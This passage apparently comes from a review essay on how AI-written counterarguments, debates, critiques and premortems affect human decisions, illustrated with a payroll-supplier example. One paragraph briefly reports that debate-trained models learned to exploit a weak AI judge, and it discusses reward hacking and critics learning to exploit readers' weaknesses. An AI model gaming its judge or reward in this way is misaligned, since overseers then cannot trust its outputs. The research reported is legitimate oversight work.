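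Another group chose first and then saw an explanation that addressed their actual choice. They learned about as much and were about as accurate, but felt less competent and less in control. Predicting the user's objection therefore seems to work about as well as asking for it, and people like it better.

These explanations raise objections and refute them. They work well when the AI is right and the user's first thought is wrong. When the AI is wrong and the user is right, they give the user a tailored argument against the correct answer. The gain in skill might protect users over time by helping them notice bad recommendations, but an owner making a single payroll decision has no chance to practise.

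#### Choosing which arguments to show

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, found that which arguments people see can matter more than whether they see any. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A simple statistical model gave them recommendations, which were right 76 percent of the time for income and 62 percent for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support the recommendation. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the study aimed to increase trust in AI advice, so its analyses defended the recommendations rather than criticized them.

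Reading the analyses did not significantly improve accuracy, whether participants saw them one at a time or all together. Li and colleagues then built an algorithm, based on records of how people had responded to the analyses, to choose which ones to show so as to lead each person to the right decision. In a second experiment, the algorithm produced, on both tasks, significantly more accurate decisions and less overreliance than other ways of presenting the analyses. It also showed fewer analyses.

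Arguments for a recommendation could make people reject it, possibly because a weak argument reveals a weak recommendation. For example, a user might doubt a supplier if the best an assistant can say for it is that its website looks modern. If this explanation is right, a developer could get some of the benefit of a counterargument section by showing the weakest supporting argument on its own. But the algorithm needed data from many similar decisions with known outcomes, which few payroll owners, or the companies that build their assistants, will have.

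### Objections left standing and cases for both sides

An unanswered objection from an AI can change many people's judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 130 people judged two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Each participant then read aloud an argument by GPT-4o against their own answer. Afterwards, 32 percent reversed their judgment on one dilemma and 37 percent on the other. People with more trust in AI were no more likely to change their answers.

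The researchers had arguments ready for both answers, so the method would have pushed people who held the opposite views the other way. Some participants might also have changed their minds if simply asked again, which the study did not test. Because the dilemmas had no correct answer, the reversals show that the objections were persuasive but not whether they improved anyone's judgment.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) was an early test on questions that have right answers. Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using a search engine or a language model. People who read the model's explanations were faster than those who used search and about as accurate, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Having the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but people who read both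 explanations still did not do significantly better than those who used search. Showing search results alongside the model's explanations was no better than showing search results alone.

The comparison with search is important because a model can write plausible cases for both sides without adding any facts. Reading both gives someone a reason to hesitate but may not settle the question, whereas a retrieved source can. For example, the owner could read excellent cases for moving and for staying and still not know the notice period.

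A later experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), had a similar result. People interacted with a language model that had guessed the answer to a question, and some also saw arguments by a language model for each of the two possible answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who did not and 75 percent for the model alone. The four-point difference between the two groups of people is within the margin of error.

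When the model's guess was wrong, however, people who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate than people who did not (p < 0.001). The model guessed wrong on about a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point improvement on those questions would account for the whole four-point difference. If the true improvement was larger, people must have lost some accuracy where the guess was right. The improvement on wrong guesses comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it is what one would hope for from a balanced case. Overall, people with both arguments still did no better than someone who accepted the model's guess every time.

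#### Debate compared with a single advocate

The most direct recent comparison comes from research on AI oversight, which aims to help people judge systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

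| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline after consultancy was not. This is encouraging for balanced cases, but it is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than those two results suggest. The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance.

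Another group read a debate and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as the first debate group. Debate may therefore help people understand a topic rather than just pick a winner, but the study can't establish that, and this group's accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

After reading a debate on the claim they were judging, people were right more often when they were confident. Overall, 61.3 percent of their answers were right, compared with 74 percent of the answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. These figures include participants who went on to discuss the debate with others. A user who feels unsure after reading both sides therefore has a reason to check the claim.

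Earlier experiments suggest that debate is likely to work when the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see. Under that condition, debate did better than consultancy, according to the review by Carro and colleagues. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer the question directly. Two models arguing about a contract neither has read can only guess at its terms. If the owner attaches the contract, the model arguing for staying can quote the notice clause, and the model arguing for moving has to respond to it.

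#### Making the user take part

Some designs also involve the user in the discussion. In one, called deliberative AI, the user and the AI each rate how strongly each consideration counts for or against a decision, then discuss the ones they rate differently. The owner might give the saving less weight than the assistant does because cash is not tight this year. Unlike an ordinary counterargument section, this lets the user's objections change the AI's position.

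Carro and colleagues tested something close to a deliberative AI. Participants discussed a claim with two models, each assigned to defend one side. Participants were 54.3 percent accurate after reading a debate and 57.1 percent accurate after the discussion, a difference that could easily be chance. But the models had to keep to their assigned sides, so they could not concede a good point as a deliberative AI should.

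Many people will skip counterargument exercises if they are optional. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) gave 85 participants, most of them students, one of four AI assistants to help them understand a concept and solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. One assistant gave short quizzes that used counterarguments, common misconceptions and questions contrasting two ideas. On average, its users saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered about 0.8.

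Users of the counterargument assistant scored higher on graded understanding than users of a plain chatbot, but not reliably. The difference was small for the concept (d = 0.32) and larger for the puzzle (d = 0.74, p = 0.08). An assistant that gave step-by-step hints had a larger effect on understanding of the puzzle (d = 1.14, p = 0.002). The plain chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the other assistants' summaries and self-tests, so even a reliable difference would not show that counterarguments alone improved understanding. Users of the counterargument assistant reported high mental effort but little frustration, which suggests that they skipped the quizzes to save time rather than because they disliked them.

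### Critiques that point at a particular flaw

Some critiques are about a particular flaw, such as an assumption about the notice period, rather than how one consideration weighs against another. Developers first studied these critiques as a way to help people grade AI output.

Two teams at OpenAI trained language models to criticise other work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to critique summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for computer code. On code with errors that a model had made naturally, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human experts in 63 percent of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, though it also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone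 and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The participants in these studies were paid to look for flaws, whereas the payroll owner wants to decide quickly. This difference matters because critics raise false alarms. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a critic points out a real flaw in 15 of the wrong answers and an imaginary one in 24 of the right ones. A user who believes every critique rejects 39 answers and makes 71 correct decisions, nine fewer than a user who ignores the critic and accepts every answer. A user who checks each alleged flaw, and judges 90 percent of them correctly, makes about 91 correct decisions.

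The same critic is therefore harmful to one user and very useful to the other. A specific critique has an advantage even when it is wrong, because the user can dismiss a false claim about page four of a contract in a minute. A vague objection, such as a warning that staff may resist the change, is hard to confirm or rule out, so a false one may put the user off good advice.

It probably makes sense to have a new session critique the finished advice, presented as someone else's work, because of the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured. The new session will still miss errors that the model wouldn't detect in anyone's work.

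Developers could also have another model judge the critiques before users see them, but a weak judge might remove good critiques and keep merely persuasive ones. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the decline was not statistically significant. Three small open-weight models all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

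Since the OpenAI studies, researchers have begun to use debate to train models as well as to assist people. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking, meaning earning a high score without doing the task properly. If developers train critics on the reactions of human readers, the critics could learn to exploit those readers' weaknesses too. Giving a critic credit whenever a user changes their mind rewards it for being convincing, whether or not it is right.

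### Dissent on instruction

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared this practice with authentic dissent, in which a group member really disagrees. Authentic dissenters stimulated more original thinking than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate they tested. The researchers also found signs that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for their existing view.

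When a model recommends a supplier and then lists reasons against it because its instructions require a list, it looks much more like the devil's advocate. The reader knows that objections would have followed any recommendation, and that the recommendation hasn't changed. They may treat the list as a formality and become more confident in the plan because they have heard the other side.

The comparison has limits, though. Nemeth and colleagues studied people in groups, where a dissenter shows conviction by risking the others' disapproval. A model takes no such risk, whether or not it was told to object. They also measured the quality of people's thinking, not whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

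Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Chiang and colleagues (2024) added a language model to groups making decisions with an AI's recommendation, and found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the model argued against it. But people in Carro and colleagues' study gained little from discussing a claim with two models that had been told which side to take. In the moral-dilemma experiment, about a third of the participants reversed their judgments, which shows that people don't simply dismiss objections an AI has been told to write. However, until the researchers told them afterwards, those participants had no way of knowing that the AI would have argued just as hard against the opposite answer.

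People seem willing to hear an AI disagree with them, at least under some conditions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent of selections, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The preference weakened when people considered letting an adviser draft messages or act for them. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, but it suggests that users will consider an objection more fairly if it starts from what they care about. For an owner who worries most about paying staff correctly, the objection would start from the eleven people with the wrong pay rather than the cost of leaving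 the contract.

Disagreement may be more useful when it comes from a different model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss their verdicts. Some judges on each panel had been given true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during the discussion when the panel combined different models and personas, but fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent when all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between these changes was significant (p < 0.001). Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, and wrong answers more often than correct ones in the mixed panels.

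A developer can probably come closest to offering authentic dissent by having a second model answer the question without seeing the first model's advice. Suppose each model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. The first model is then wrong on 16 of the 32 questions where they disagree, but on only 4 of the 68 where they agree. Users can therefore treat disagreement as a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong, but they can't use the presence of an objection this way if every answer has one.

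In practice, models share many of their errors. If the second model repeated 12 of the first model's 20 mistakes, the two would disagree on only 16 questions. The first model would still be wrong on half of those, so disagreement would be as good a reason to check as before. But agreement would be less reassuring, because 12 of the 84 answers on which the models agreed would be wrong. So a developer who shows the second opinion only when it differs should avoid implying that the advice is safe when no second opinion appears.

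## Premortems written by people and by models

Two models can agree and both be wrong. A premortem doesn't depend on anyone disagreeing, because everyone starts from the assumption of failure. The procedure that later researchers have tested comes from Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
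3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

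Klein expects a premortem to work better than asking what might go wrong, partly because of what he calls prospective hindsight. People who assume that a plan has failed have to explain why, whereas people who treat failure as a possibility can dismiss it as unlikely. He also expects it to make criticism socially easier. Criticising a popular plan can look disloyal, but once the leader has told the team to assume that it failed, everyone is expected to explain why.

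One of his examples is a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it and the project succeeded. This story supports the social explanation better than the psychological one, because members of the project already knew the important facts and needed a reason to speak rather than help imagining what might go wrong.

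### The 30 percent figure

Klein's article cites only one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that people in this experiment gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein reports that they found prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

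Suppose the payroll owner and a few colleagues list ten ways the move could fail, and four of them are real threats. If Klein's version were right, a premortem would help them identify about five real threats. According to the actual finding, they would list 13 ways the move could fail, but the number of real threats could still be four. The list would then be harder to use, because only 31 percent of it would be worth acting on instead of 40 percent.

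EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a position paper by contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, repeats the mistake. It states that the method increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30 percent. The correct version gives little support to AI-written premortems, since language models easily produce long lists.

### Confidence

The best-supported effect of a premortem is that it makes people less confident in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or served as a control group (Dickinson, 2018, *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*). The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone, according to *The premortem*.

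The comparison with the cons-only group is the most informative because that group and the premortem group both looked only for faults. The larger drop after a premortem therefore probably comes from assuming that the failure had already happened.

The students then suggested solutions, and their confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. That could be reasonable, because a plan deserves more confidence once its problems are fixed. But simply writing down a solution may also be enough to make people feel better. The plan was hypothetical and had no outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the students' confidence was most accurate before the premortem, after it or after the solutions.

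Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. When an owner's confidence in a plan drops from 80 to 60 percent, the new estimate is more accurate only if such plans succeed less than 70 percent of the time.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether a premortem's effect on confidence depends on doing it in a group. Students evaluated a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a suspected security breach. In one experiment, 53 students either did a premortem, imagined that the plan had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. The premortem reduced confidence more than either alternative. In another, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups, with no significant difference in how far their confidence fell.

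The second experiment had only 43 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had no boss to offend, so they had little need for permission to speak. The result is still encouraging for someone who consults a chatbot alone, because it suggests that a person can become more cautious without a meeting. However, the students imagined the failure themselves, and someone who reads a model's premortem might not.

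### Finding the right risks

A long list is useful if it includes the problems that would actually occur. The best test of this is a study by Gallop and colleagues, also reported in Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2017). "Black swans" here are unprecedented, potentially catastrophic risks that are hard to predict.

*The premortem* describes an experiment in which researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

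Premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying the black swans that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario. This last result is especially valuable because it is based on comparing the lists with what happened, whereas experts can give high scores to a plausible risk that never comes true.

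The study is small, because 101 people in teams of that size make only about ten teams per technique. A more basic limitation is that the scenario came from a case in which something went wrong, so a technique that led people to predict disaster for every plan would also have done well. Counting false alarms would have required a second scenario based on a project that went smoothly.

Some support comes from auditing, where the people doing the exercise know the subject well. Dickinson summarises an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Those who used a premortem identified more potential frauds, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

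The most extensive field record comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility whose contractors began using premortems soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG reviewed 39 sessions, in which participants identified 1,232 risks. Sessions lasted about three hours on average and yielded an average of 32 risks each, with a range of 11 to 60. Of the 425 risks that project teams later entered in their official risk registers, 313 (74 percent) came from premortems.

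That 74 percent is partly due to the teams holding the premortem first. EFCOG credited it with every obvious risk, and later reviews could add only what was left. If the other reviews had come first, they might have scored just as well. EFCOG also had no comparison group, and it counted the risks people wrote down, not the ones that later happened.

The projects rated 13 percent of the premortem risks as high, 6 percent as force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control, and the rest as moderate or low. If the same proportions held for an average list of 32 risks, about six would be serious. A team can sort its list by having each member put stickers on the three risks that worry them most, as EFCOG suggests, but someone who receives 32 unranked risks from a model has to sort them alone.

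### From a list to a better plan

Teams can find risks without reducing them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, during a year-long project to build computer games. Early in the year, each team rated its design, did a premortem and revised its plan. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. A common worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branches, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

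The gap makes sense because a team can promise to communicate better without giving anything up that day, while cutting levels means losing something it wants to make. With the payroll move, the owner may likewise readily agree to "monitor the transfer closely" but be much less willing to wait three months for the saving.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer measured action more systematically in *Problems with Premortems*. Their four studies had 2,345 participants and covered basketball playoff predictions (937 people), fantasy football (708), personal health goals (615) and anagrams (85, in a pilot). Participants made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that they had failed and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others explained an imagined success, explained an outcome the researchers left open, or did no exercise. Participants then had a chance to improve their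 results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

The premortem reduced overconfidence but did not affect whether people took action. This may be partly because they tended to blame outside causes, and someone who expects to fail through bad luck has no obvious next step. The researchers treat this tendency as a self-serving bias. Blaming outside causes may often be accurate in sport, because a person predicting the playoffs has no control over injuries, but it is harder to defend in the study of health goals.

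An outside cause in a premortem can still be useful if it leads to a decision the user can make. For example, "The old supplier sent the files late" sounds like an excuse on its own, but it could lead the owner to keep the old contract until the files arrive.

*Premortem light* (2016) reported better results from 48 cadets in an officer training programme, who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall.

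This is stronger evidence than a fall in confidence, because the teams carried out their plans and the researchers scored what they did. But the cadets could change a plan on the spot and soon see whether it worked, unlike a games studio that has spent months designing levels. The comparison was with the cadets' normal routine, so another structured check might have helped as much.

### How a premortem becomes a ritual

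Premortems are much more popular than the research justifies. Dickinson's Google search for them in March 2018 returned 278,000 results, when only a handful of experiments were available.

Klein himself has objected to how some people use the method. He wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, an unpublished 2019 paper about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, with the investment writers Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson. In a Capital Allocators podcast interview, *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, the three discussed when the exercise falls short and how to do it properly.

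For example, an analyst at an investment firm who has spent months on a company and wants approval to buy its shares might fill in the premortem section of the firm's template with a recession, a new competitor and higher interest rates. These risks are real, but they apply to most companies, and nobody would reject the purchase because of them. The document would then look balanced, even though no colleague had written down an independent doubt and nobody had changed the plan.

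Leaders can try to get better answers from a premortem by making it more enjoyable. McDermott (2023), of the research organisation MITRE, recommends a playful tone, with a crystal ball that never lies, and suggests appealing to people's desire to show off their cleverness. That may discourage stock answers, but it could also favour ingenious reasons for failure over likely ones. McDermott adds that a premortem can take less than half an hour, so skipping the discussion saves little time.

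An organisation could check whether its premortems affect decisions by recording what changes after each one. If a firm has run 50 premortems and never delayed, altered or dropped a plan, either its plans were all excellent or the premortems were a formality. Counting changes is a better measure than counting the risks listed, but it doesn't prove that premortems work, because a change can also make a good plan worse.

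AI-written premortems resemble the analyst's template. In both, the author who makes the recommendation also explains how it could fail, without input from anyone else, and does so because someone asked for that kind of text.

### What models can foresee

No published trial appears to have tested whether people make better decisions after reading an AI-written premortem. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons that students and GPT-4 gave when evaluating the same plan. They describe this qualitative case study as a first step, and it did not test what readers do with the reasons.

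Research on forecasting gives some idea of how good the lists might be. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can predict their cruxes, the questions on which their conclusions will depend. To find the cruxes, they had a model forecast the same event several times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They then compared these with the cruxes that a model named without seeing any of the forecasts.

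Most of the evidence comes from 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game. For each game, the researchers pooled 25 cruxes that the model had predicted and 25 that they had found by comparing forecasts, then grouped cruxes with the same meaning. On average, 13.4 percent of the groups contained both predicted and found cruxes, compared with 39.2 percent if those labels were shuffled at random. On 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 percent and, with shuffled labels, 70.9 percent.

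The models therefore listed different questions from the ones that divided their forecasts. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model listed whether free throws would become decisive, but the questions that divided its forecasts included how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Instructing the model to be more specific did not increase the overlap between the two sets of questions, which stayed at about 17 percent.

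An assistant might make the same mistake with the payroll move. Its premortem could describe a staff revolt, while its recommendation depends on whether it happens to assume thirty days' notice or six months'. A developer could discover this by generating the advice several times and comparing the assumptions. Reading the assumptions off one finished answer takes less work. In the basketball study, that method came much closer to a random sample of the cruxes than asking in advance did, but it covered only 28.6 percent of the cruxes found by comparing forecasts.

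The predicted cruxes may still have been useful. A question on which every forecast agrees can still decide the outcome, and an assumption that is wrong in every run would never show up as a disagreement. Reber and colleagues also counted all cruxes equally, so the ones missing from the models' predictions may not have mattered much. The main basketball runs used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers note that only a human study could show whether the cruxes they found help people make better forecasts.

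In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) took 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price reflects the estimated probability. For each one, eight models wrote a question about a development that should be settled within a particular 30-day window and should change the odds. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when that development was settled.

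Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model scored an average of 0.016 bits, a measure of how much beliefs changed, compared with 0.007 bits for moments picked at random. For a market that starts at 50 percent, those scores are equivalent to moving to about 57 and 55 percent. The best models therefore did only slightly better than chance at picking out the news that would matter, and the weaker ones did not reliably beat chance.

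In the same results, scores correlated strongly with the models' general capability (r = 0.90), so the more capable models released since then will probably do better. Questions from the higher-scoring models also improved other forecasters' predictions on average, which suggests that a good list can help a forecaster who had no part in writing it.

#### Fixing the plan first

A model can also look for possible failures before it shows the user a plan. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans that GPT-5.4 wrote for 100 tasks. Instructing the model to check for possible failures before writing the plan reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, from 0.55 to 0.37 per plan.

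If the assistant identifies a risk that the year-to-date figures won't transfer, it can recommend that the payroll owner run both systems for one pay period before the old account closes. The owner might gain more from this recommendation than from a story about what went wrong, and can benefit from it without reading a premortem.

After such a repair, though, a premortem on the finished plan is less useful, because the model has already dealt with the failures it could foresee and fix. The remaining risks should be ones that only the owner can resolve, such as a clause in a contract the model hasn't seen. If there are none, a model that has to write a premortem anyway will probably list generic risks that fit any plan.

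### The list and the exercise

A human premortem produces a list of risks, and it also makes people think, speak and reconsider. A model can easily write the list, but the other benefits are harder to get that way.

| Part of Klein's exercise | When a model writes the premortem |
|---|---|
| Everyone assumes that the plan has failed | The text assumes it, but the reader may not |
| People write down their own reasons before hearing others | The reader starts with a finished list |
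| Staff can raise awkward doubts | The model has no job to lose, but the staff are still silent |
| The team pools what its members know | The model has its training, the conversation and any files it can open |
| The manager strengthens the plan | The reader still has to do this, unless the model revises the plan |

Klein's story about the air-campaign software shows the difference. A model could have warned that demanding software might run slowly on old laptops, but it could not have known that the developers had a shortcut they were keeping to themselves. The warning would have been valuable if nobody on the team had thought of the problem, but someone had, and the team lacked an occasion on which that person would speak.

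The payroll owner may have a similar problem if, for example, a clerk calculates the night-shift allowances in a private spreadsheet that the new supplier cannot import. A model cannot list this problem unless someone gives it that information. The owner could show the clerk the model's premortem and ask what is missing. The clerk may find it easier to add to a machine's objections than to be the first to criticise the boss's plan. No study has tested this approach, but it would preserve more of Klein's method than having the owner read the list alone.

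EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card" to premortems, meaning someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. A model is better suited to this role than to replacing the whole team. It can suggest problems that are common in other firms, while the people involved supply the facts about their own firm.

Asking for a premortem may also lead a model to raise objections it would otherwise withhold. Okumura's four models raised far more doubts about a business finding when the user asked them to reconsider it than when the user wanted advice. Similarly, a model may leave out a weakness when asked for a plan but name it when asked how the plan failed. As with people, this produces more objections but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

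Assuming that a plan has failed is riskier in a written premortem than in a meeting. A model can explain the failure of a sound plan as fluently as the failure of a bad one, and can add vivid, invented details, such as eleven people receiving the wrong pay. In a meeting, colleagues know the failure is imagined and can challenge one another's reasons. A lone reader might take the story as a prediction and reject good advice, or realise that the model would have written such a story about any plan and ignore it. It may be safer for the text to state the assumption behind the story. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people changed their assessment of an AI's plan more often after an exercise about the plan's assumptions than after "what if" questions, though not necessarily for the better.

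Researchers could separate the benefit of writing a premortem from the benefit of having the list by giving some people lists that others had written. Suppose 100 business owners receive AI advice and write their own premortems on it. Another 100 receive the same advice, and each reads a premortem by one of the first 100. Both groups have the same lists, so if the writers make better decisions, writing must have added something. If the readers do just as well, and both groups do better than owners who get no premortem, the benefit comes from the list. Another group could read premortems by a model, to show whether its lists are as useful as people's. The trial should include sound plans as well as flawed ones, so that people can't do well by rejecting everything.

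## Whether users should read objections or produce them

Writing an objection takes more work than reading one, and that work may be part of what improves the decision. To object to the payroll move, the owner has to search their own memory, and might recall that the last change of supplier disrupted the pension deductions. Reading a finished list doesn't require that search. But people are often bad at arguing against a plan they like, and a model can raise problems they would never have thought of.

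### What writing reasons does

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In one experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each, before saying how confident they were. Only writing reasons against the answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Reasons in favour made no difference, probably because people had already thought of them when they chose.

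The participants were judging their own answers rather than an AI's, and the exercise made their confidence more accurate without improving their choices. An owner who writes down one objection might go from 95 to 80 percent sure of the move and still sign the contract next month. Being less sure helps only if it leads the owner to check the contract.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People tend to find more fault with the study that contradicts them, and telling participants to be as objective as possible did little to change this. Telling them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite worked much better. A caveat that tells users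 to think critically is closer to the instruction to be objective.

Lord and colleagues also found that materials that made the opposite possibility more salient reduced bias. People may therefore not need to think of every alternative themselves.

Asking for too many objections can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Participants learned how a historical conflict had ended and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled and saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. An owner asked to list ten ways the payroll move could fail might likewise give up after four and feel reassured.

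### What the model's list removes

A model can list ten objections to any plan in seconds, so the user doesn't have to struggle to think of them. This avoids the problem that Sanna and colleagues found, but it could cause the opposite one. A reader who sees ten objections appear so easily might conclude that a sound plan is shaky.

The list also removes the search through the owner's memory, but it doesn't have to remove the work of judging whether an objection applies. How much of that work the owner does depends partly on what the assistant asks for:

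| What the assistant shows | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|
| "The notice period may be longer than you expect." | Notice the sentence and decide whether to act on it |
| Four possible problems, with a request to pick the most serious | Compare each one with what they know about the firm |
| "What notice period does your contract state?" | Open the contract and find the clause |
| "Write down one way this move could go wrong." | Think of a problem and judge how serious it is |

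Only the question about the contract requires the owner to check an outside source. Checking takes less imagination than writing an objection, but it is more likely to settle the matter.

### Making people stop before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

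In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some worked without AI. These are the results for identifying the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
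| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people who never saw the AI's suggestions still did far better on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so losses where the AI was right must have offset most of the gains where it was wrong. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy where the AI was right fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent.

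The designs were less unpopular with participants than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated them as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences were not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the benefit went mostly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy mental effort. This was true of the full task, which was to find both the right ingredient and the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, the share of these participants who did both rose from 2 to 11 percent, while among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not significant. But the two groups gained almost equally at identifying the ingredient (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). The people who enjoyed mental effort were also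 the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

None of these designs prompted people for an objection. They gave people time or a reason to form their own view, and people may have responded by solving the problem themselves rather than criticising the AI's answer.

### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking users for objections. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. One group selected a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from options that GPT-4o had written or by typing their own answer. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises,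 and a fourth did neither.

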